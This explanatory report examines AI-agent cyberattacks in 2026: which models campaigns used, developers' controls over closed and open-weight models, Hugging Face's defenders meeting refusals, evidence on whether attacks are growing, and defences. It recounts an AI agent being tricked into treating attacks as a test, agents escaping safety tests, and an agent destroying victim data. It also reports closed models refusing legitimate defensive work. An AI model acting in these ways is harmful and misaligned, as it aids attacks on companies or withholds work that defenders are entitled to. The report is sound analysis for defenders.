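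### Which model the Cairn operator used

Claims Journal reported that the campaign "appeared" to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding tool that can run other developers' models, but Fortune described both as models and dropped the "appeared", which could lead readers to think that Anthropic's AI had helped break into a hundred companies.

Antipov adds that, judging by the workflow names, the operator had connected Claude Code to a model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If so, a DeepSeek model did the hacking through an Anthropic program, possibly without any Claude model taking part. The names are weak evidence, because an operator can switch models without changing the label, and the researchers had no bills to check them against. Claude may have done some of the work, but the name "Claude Code" is little evidence that it did.

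Which model the operator used affects who could have stopped the campaign. Anthropic had a chance to notice the attacks and cut off access if the operator was using Claude, but it had no conversations to inspect if the operator was using only DeepSeek.

Claims Journal, citing an August report by Gambit Security, mentions Russian-speaking extortionists who used Cursor to break into seven organisations. Cursor is also a coding tool that works with several developers' models, so its name doesn't identify the model either.

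| Attack | Harness | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Claude Code | Claude | Closed |
| knaithe's agent, May 2026 | Hermes Agent | A DeepSeek model | Open-weight |
| Novice, reported June 2026 | Claude Code, some Codex | Claude, probably also an OpenAI model | Closed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test software | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed |
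| Cairn operator, September 2026 | Cairn and Claude Code | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight |

Closed models outnumber open-weight ones in this table, but the cases aren't a fair sample. A closed model's developer can find misuse in its own records and report it, but nobody keeps such records for a model that a criminal has downloaded. Both DeepSeek cases came to light only because the operators left something exposed on the internet, so attackers probably use open-weight models more often than the published cases suggest.

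### What a developer can control

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company responds to misuse of Claude. Detection tools, staff and outside partners flag suspicious activity, and investigators review it and try to identify who is responsible. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. After analysing the accounts, it updated its classifiers, programs that sort activity by risk. It also expanded its use of probes, which measure activity inside a model as it runs.

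Governments can also block the distribution of a closed model. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration had received reports that someone had bypassed Fable's guardrails on hacking tasks.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control, but only over the copies that people run elsewhere:

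| What the developer can do | Closed model | Open-weight model on the developer's own service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it refuse harmful requests | Yes, and tighten the limits later | Yes, and tighten the limits later | Only through the original training, which users can alter |
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban a user | Yes | Yes, but the user can download the model | No |
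| Withdraw the model | Yes | From the service only | No |

The middle column may apply to the Cairn campaign. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash for anyone to download, but it also sells access by the token (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The model has 552 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 552 gigabytes of memory and require several data-centre chips. Many criminals would find it easier to pay DeepSeek or another company that hosts the model.

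If the operator did that, the host could have monitored the campaign and closed the account. It isn't clear which company, if any, that would have been. A ban from the host would have disrupted the operator less than a ban from Claude, because the operator could have kept using the same model elsewhere.

### Attackers who used Claude

A developer's control over a closed model doesn't stop attackers from using it. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes attacks that used three of its model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In one case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted roughly fifty organisations. They had AI agents search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of their workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

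In another case, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It banned the Hunan group's accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. After a series of data thefts by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, it also contacted victims. These measures stopped people from using Claude for more attacks, but in many cases the attackers had already taken the data.

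Bans work less well against stolen keys. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on other people's keys, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. As Anthropic points out, a thief's activity looks like the key owner's. The company can cancel the key, but that cuts off a paying customer, and the thief can move on to another key. Exposures like the one at OpenCode are therefore a problem for AI developers as well as for the customers who get the bill.

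Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may well explain this, but the export controls in June may also have given attackers less chance to try these models, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### The case for limits on open weights

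Jessica Ji told Forlini that attackers don't need the most capable closed models because they can use "similarly-capable" open ones, which may be harder to set up but cost less.

*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a test by the security company Enclave in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took control of all 11 vulnerable targets. Four targets without the flaws stayed secure, and the accepted runs cost $4.65 in total. Enclave checked every attack and found that six had followed the planned route and five had got in another way. The unplanned routes still count as break-ins, but they may have been easier than the ones the test was meant to measure. The test was also small, with only 15 targets.

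The outside evidence Franzen received was less dramatic. It suggested that the model offers a lot for its price but is not clearly more intelligent than its rivals.

DeepSeek's pricing particularly suits agents, which reread much of the same text at every step. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens for new input but only $0.003 for text it has recently processed, so the lower rate can apply to most of what an agent reads.

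Some attackers still seem to think the best closed models are worth a lot of effort. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. Downloading an open model would have been much simpler if one had suited this person's purposes just as well.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known critic of open weights in this debate. In the October article, Forlini cites his warning of widespread and potentially devastating attacks, and says Amodei and others think the government may need to restrict open models. Forlini links to a milder position statement that Anthropic published in July. In it, Amodei writes that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and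 nobody can withdraw them after release. He ranks misuse for cyber or biological attacks as his second concern, after the concern that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it releases the weights.

Amodei also rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He argues that it would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

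That could still limit distribution, if regulators stopped developers from releasing a model that failed. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to such a model. He accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. An agreement on hacking seems harder to reach, since governments do so much hacking themselves.

Amodei wrote the statement partly in reply to an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the letter, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't. Amodei agreed with much of it, including its point that open models strengthen competition. But he disagreed that broad access necessarily helps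 defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if open ones became harder to release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, warn of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal answers part of this criticism because it would also cover closed models and would exempt less capable ones. But a large company can still afford the tests more easily than a small one.

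### The refusal at Hugging Face

People who think open models help defenders more than attackers often cite Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it first sent the log to closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the model developers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

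Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct the attack and work out which login details the agents had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so none of those details left the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the closed models at first. In a later report, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", so the refusal was partial, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Forlini's October article credits GLM with helping to "fend off" the attack. The work Hugging Face describes was mainly investigation, although knowing which passwords to cancel does help to keep an intruder out.

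Sacks concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He also claimed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. Hugging Face was more cautious than Sacks in its own disclosure. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack.

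Closed-model developers could also solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance and refusing fewer of their requests. Anthropic's September report mentions "trusted access programs" and attackers' attempts to get into them. An approved defender would still have to send passwords and attack data to another company during a break-in, which Hugging Face avoided by using GLM.

A bigger weakness of the case as evidence about open weights is that the attackers' side had no open model. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whether the agents were using a closed or an open model. OpenAI has since identified two models, both its own and both closed. The case therefore shows that an open model can help defend against closed ones, but it can't be used to weigh that benefit against the help open models might give attackers.

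OpenCode does not seem to be a second example of defenders meeting a refusal. After the story of the refusal and the switch to GLM, Forlini introduces the attack on OpenCode with the words "The same thing happened". This probably refers only to an attack by an agent, because the details that follow are about the attack and the customers' losses. OpenCode's email and public post, as Poireault quoted them, concern unauthorised access and exposed keys.

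### What would settle the argument

The value of closed models' guardrails depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Researchers could measure this by running the best of each in the same harness, against the same targets and with the same budget, leaving the closed models' guardrails on. If the open models did as well, the guardrails would be delaying defenders while barely slowing criminals, and Sacks would have a good point. If they did clearly worse, the guardrails would be keeping useful capabilities from attackers, at least until the open models caught up. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so even on his view the delay could be short.

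It is also unclear what attackers would have done without a particular open model. The Cairn campaign began 16 days after DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on September 9, but knaithe's agent was already running on a DeepSeek model in May. Without V4.1 Flash, the Cairn operator might have used an older model and broken into fewer sites. Records from operators who changed models partway through a campaign could show how much difference the new model made.

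The evidence from defenders is even thinner. Hugging Face specialises in open models and could set up GLM 5.2 during an emergency. Most of the shops that the Cairn operator attacked probably couldn't, and might depend on a security company or a closed model. A survey of security teams could measure how often closed models refused legitimate work, how much time the teams lost and what they used instead. Public accounts are a poor substitute, because companies have more reason to report a refusal during an attack than to report that a closed model worked.

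## Whether such attacks are growing and whether known defences hold

The headline of Forlini's Fortune article attributed a "growing wave" of cyber attacks to powerful AI models. Showing growth requires counting the same kind of attack in the same way in two periods, and nobody has published such a count for attacks by AI agents. The evidence consists of separate cases, figures on what criminals discuss online, and Anthropic's study of accounts it banned.

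### The two Gambit cases

Gambit Security's August 2026 case concerns Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group that used Cursor. According to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026), the hackers tricked Cursor's AI agent into treating the attacks as a test. Reuters counted at least seven breached companies, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* counts ten victims between April 8 and May 26. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* reports seven confirmed breaches and ten networks in which the agent worked.

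The agent ran on Claude Sonnet and didn't always achieve what the operator wanted. OODA Loop compares it to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. The case is good evidence that criminals use agents, but humans closely supervised these agents.

Gambit's September case is much more like the one in Fortune. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Eyal Sela (2026), who directs threat intelligence at Gambit, reconstructed it from the operator's server. Sela counted 105 attack projects between September 10 and 15, and at least 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees". Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, reported 25 compromised companies. The agents took at least 600,000 card records, all from two companies, and planted card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

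Sela had better evidence than Snorre Fagerland got from the panels in October. The server held stolen data, and Gambit found card-stealing code on live websites. For the remaining breaches, Sela relied on logs and the agents' own claims, because the claims Gambit could check were accurate. Sela warns that a few errors are possible but thinks the campaign was larger than reported.

Sela calls the campaign "almost entirely unattended", yet the operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, an average of seven or eight per session. Most were short orders to read a report and start, or to try a particular next step. This operator fits the word "babysitter" better than the one Fortune wrote about.

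The two attackers may be the same person. Both gave instructions in Chinese and used Cairn against online shops, probably with the same DeepSeek model. Gambit published its findings on September 22 and worked with partners to take down the operator's servers. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that Cloudflare saw the attacker keep creating new servers. The campaign against 1,200 sites began on September 25. The resemblance is weak evidence because anyone can download these tools, but if one operator ran both campaigns, two of the best-known cases in the "wave" are a single case.

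### How the cases came to light

Other security companies published similar cases that autumn. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that TrendAI analysed, and Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator whose 12 agents targeted organisations in 11 countries. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* relays a report that suspected state-linked operators used agents to compromise 85 user accounts in early July. The number of published cases has grown since Anthropic reported its espionage case in November 2025, but that number also depends on how researchers find attacks, so attacks may not have grown at the same rate.

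| Attack | When it took place (2026) | When it became public | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra | April 8 to late May | August 27 | A server the hackers left unsecured |
| State-linked intrusion | From July 1 | August 12 | An archive of 1,395 files about the operation |
| Online retailers (Gambit) | July to September | September 22 | The operator's server, left open |
| 1,200 shopping sites (Cairn) | From September 25 | October 19 | Panels left open |
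| Payment processors | November 17 to 25 | November 30 | The operator's server, left open |

In at least four of these five cases, the operator left the evidence where strangers could find it. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a Cisco Talos analysis, also draws on prompt logs from attackers' own machines. Operators who secure their servers hardly appear in this record, and they are probably more capable.

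That bias alone wouldn't create a false trend, because if one operator in ten is careless every year, twice as many exposed servers would suggest twice as many operators. But researchers are also searching harder, which could create one. Gambit's September report prompted Fagerland's search, which led to another discovery.

Publication delays also distort the apparent timing of attacks. Gambit's report came out three months after the last Aur0ra attack, but SOCRadar's came out only five days after the last recorded attack on the payment processors. As researchers get faster, reports of old and new cases come out close together, which makes the autumn look busier than it was.

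Most of these researchers also work for companies that sell protection, which may affect which cases they publish and how they present them. A company has little to gain from reporting attacks by agents that failed. This is no reason to think the researchers invented the attacks, and victims confirmed some of the breaches in October.

Some government agencies, which don't have this commercial motive, have issued warnings. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports one from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency. In August, three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers (Riley, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*, 2026). Both warnings concern AI-assisted attacks, a much wider category than attacks that agents carry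 out.

### What criminals talk about

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Bitsight measured discussion instead of attacks, tracking thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents and two related technical terms rose 67 percent, and AI discussion as a whole rose 45 percent. To check whether the forums had just become busier, the researchers also counted older topics. Mentions of ransomware fell 49 percent and phishing 8.5 percent, though the researchers think police takedowns and moves to private channels explain part of the ransomware decline.

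More discussion on hacking forums does not necessarily mean more attacks. One forum seller claimed that an autonomous hacking tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the claim. Some of this discussion reflects worry about AI, and *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Sophos that found forum members afraid AI would take their work.

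Results also depend heavily on who is counting. According to HSToday's *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report Highlights Rise in Agentic AI Cybercrime*, the intelligence company Flashpoint counted 362,000 mentions of AI-related crime in November 2025 and more than 6 million in December, a rise of about 1,500 percent. Repeated posts or a change in what the company collected seem more likely explanations than an equally large increase in criminal activity.

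Attacks by agents could also multiply without any increase in attacks overall, if criminals are switching to agents from older methods. Bitsight's *2026 State of the Underground* reports 41 percent fewer observed breaches in 2025, but 19 percent more attacks by ransomware groups. These figures predate the campaigns of 2026, but they are a reason not to assume that every agent attack adds to the total.

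### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), comes closest to measuring how attackers' behaviour changed. It covers the 832 banned accounts from the year to March 2026 whose activity the researchers knew in enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations.

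They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

Attackers also asked for slightly different kinds of help. Looking up user accounts inside a network and automated data theft became more common, by 8.9 and 6.2 percent, while building tools fell 12 percent and phishing 8.6 percent. An attacker listing a network's users has usually already got in, so the change suggests that attackers are using AI more during live break-ins.

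Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The share of higher-risk accounts rose from 33 to 56 percent, or from about one for every two low-risk accounts to about five for every four. For detection alone to explain this, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible but seems like a lot for six months, so attackers' behaviour probably did change.

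However, the study is weaker evidence about autonomous attacks than its risk scores might suggest. Of the 832 accounts, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines in a victim's network. The data end in March 2026, before any of the attacks in the table above, and cover only Claude users whom Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is a rising share of risky accounts, not a rising number of accounts.

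They also attribute the lack of a common count partly to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack or chooses its own targets. The espionage group of November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. An analyst who recorded only the techniques could not tell its campaign from one carried out by hand. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE.

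Tallies based on news reports avoid this problem, but they will record more incidents whenever journalists take more interest in the subject. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on Aur0ra, *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), relies on press coverage.

### The Binance theft

Even with a good set of categories, investigators would still have to find out whether attackers used AI at all. At the end of October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance did not publish its first account of the attack until November 3.

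Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the theft, although the quoted sentence is about hacking in general. Zhao later told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Without an earlier figure to compare it with, that number doesn't show a trend either.

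Binance's account describes a fairly traditional operation that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's computer. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, reviewed the known steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* and concluded, "None of it required a model." Segal thought the only new element was that on October 20 the attacker used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

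Segal's argument covers only what the theft required, and the hackers may still have used AI where they didn't need it. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers, whom the FBI blames for the theft, use AI to research targets and deceive people. A fake recruiter's message looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. However, the steps Segal lists match what Binance reported.

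This affects any total of losses from "AI attacks", because one theft of $6.3 billion would outweigh every agent attack described so far. Someone could include it because the attackers misused an AI tool, or leave it out because no agent is known to have carried out the break-in. Lawfare describes another case that is hard to classify, the extortion group FulcrumSec, which breaks in by simple methods and uses AI only afterwards, to analyse the stolen data and press victims for more money.

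### The August warning

On August 27, the day Gambit's Aur0ra findings came out, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories warn of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare.

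Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the letter, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and financial companies including Visa and Citigroup. They ask every organisation to treat fixing its most dangerous weaknesses as an emergency, and security companies to test their products against the latest AI. They also ask governments to fund the defence of essential services, and AI developers to give defenders access to models, money and practical help.

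In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says he thinks the internet could become more secure than it has ever been if companies improve basic security and give their security teams AI. He reasons that owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and can look first.

Many of the signatories sell the AI and security products that the letter recommends. They also promised little. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter contains no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts. The forecast was reasonable, and the campaigns of the next three months fit it, but without a count of attacks nobody can check whether they became "far more widespread".

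### What the sceptics dispute

Three weeks after the letter, CyberScoop published *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), which reported the views of several security experts who thought the alarm had gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability.

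These experts were mostly answering a bigger claim than the one in the letter. Dario Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models can't escape and run elsewhere because they need machines that exist only in data centres.

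Both objections seem strong against the idea of an AI takeover. They are less relevant to a criminal who rents a model to attack shops, since that model doesn't have to escape from anywhere. Hartman's controls suit a company that runs its own agents, and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a criminal won't restrict the permissions of an agent that is supposed to break in.

In the October Axios article *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, Sabin (2026) reported that agents which broke out of safety tests had mostly copied methods human hackers have used for decades, such as stolen logins and exposed keys. The point applies to criminals as well. Jack Cable, who co-founded the security company Corridor and helped investigate some of these incidents, called the hacks "quite rudimentary". Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, said none of the attacks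 were new, but that one person with AI could now run them at scale.

Exceptions include the Hugging Face case, where, Brockman writes, the agents combined leaked passwords with previously unknown flaws, and a case in which Cairn agents found an unknown flaw in medical software. Still, the letter's signatories and the sceptics largely agree on the remedy. The signatories blame old bugs, excessive permissions, unpatched software and weak logins, and Cable says defenders have known how to prevent most of these weaknesses for decades.

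### Defences against a fast and patient attacker

A defence that only makes each attempt less likely to work is weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of attempts. An attacker who tries once gets in 5 percent of the time, but an agent that tries 50 times gets in 92 percent of the time, if every try has the same independent chance. The real figure should be lower, because a filter that blocks one attempt will often block similar ones. Even so, an agent that is cheap to run and keeps trying will get past such a filter more often than a person who gets bored and stops.

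Taking a system off the public internet stops an agent from reaching it from outside, however often the agent tries. This defence has become more valuable. Forgotten pages used to be fairly safe because few hackers would spend a day looking for them, but in the intrusion that impressed Fagerland the agents turned to a management page, and SharkNinja's breach was on a minor support site. An owner can find such pages first by listing every system visible from outside, and then shut down the ones nobody needs.

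Installing patches promptly still closes known flaws completely, but companies have less time to do it. Riley cites CrowdStrike's finding that attackers picked up 88 percent of newly published sample exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. A company that installs updates once a month leaves a new flaw open for 15 days on average. It would need to patch internet-facing systems within a day or two, or disconnect them until it can.

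Patches don't fix mistakes in a shop's own code, because no supplier is looking for them. Sela found that the agents mostly took different routes into different companies, so blocking one known route would have protected few of the other companies. Owners have to find these mistakes themselves. The letter's advice to use AI makes most sense here, because an agent that can spend 23 hours testing a shop for a criminal can do the same for its owner.

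Requiring a code from the owner's phone at login would have stopped much of the FortiGate campaign, which relied on weak passwords, because guessing passwords faster doesn't help an attacker who lacks the code. But this check protects only the login page. In one of the break-ins that Sela reconstructed, the agents got past it because they had already reached the place where the shop stored its codes.

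Limiting what each password or key can do is a more reliable defence against stolen credentials than replacing them regularly. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents could have used a stolen key long before a company that changes its keys every three months replaced it. A key that can read only one folder is of little use to a thief, however fast the attack. Segal's list of what went wrong at Binance includes reused credentials and an overly broad permission, so the same limits would also have helped against that much more traditional attack.

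Speed is the biggest problem for detection. The PaperCut hacker controlled some organisations' whole networks within minutes of getting in, too fast for a security team that reads its alerts the next morning. In an earlier Gambit case, a hacker used AI to steal Mexican government records. Sela concluded from that case that attacks had become faster than standard detection and response, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Defenders therefore need software that can suspend an account or disconnect a server without waiting for a person, which will sometimes lock out a legitimate user.

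Persistent attacks help defenders somewhat, because an agent that tries hundreds of things over 23 hours leaves hundreds of failed requests in the site's logs. The company has most of a day to notice them before the break-in succeeds.

Some intrusions will succeed anyway, and agents can do damage that their operators didn't intend. In at least one of Gambit's cases, an agent destroyed the victim's data while removing traces of the attack. A backup that the intruder can't reach protects against both this kind of loss and deliberate encryption.

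This advice is not new. A large bank probably follows most of it already, but a mid-sized online shop may have no security staff. The letter asks governments to start with essential services, naming hospitals, water utilities and local governments. Online shops, which the agents attacked in September and October, would have to pay for their own defences or rely on the companies that host their sites.
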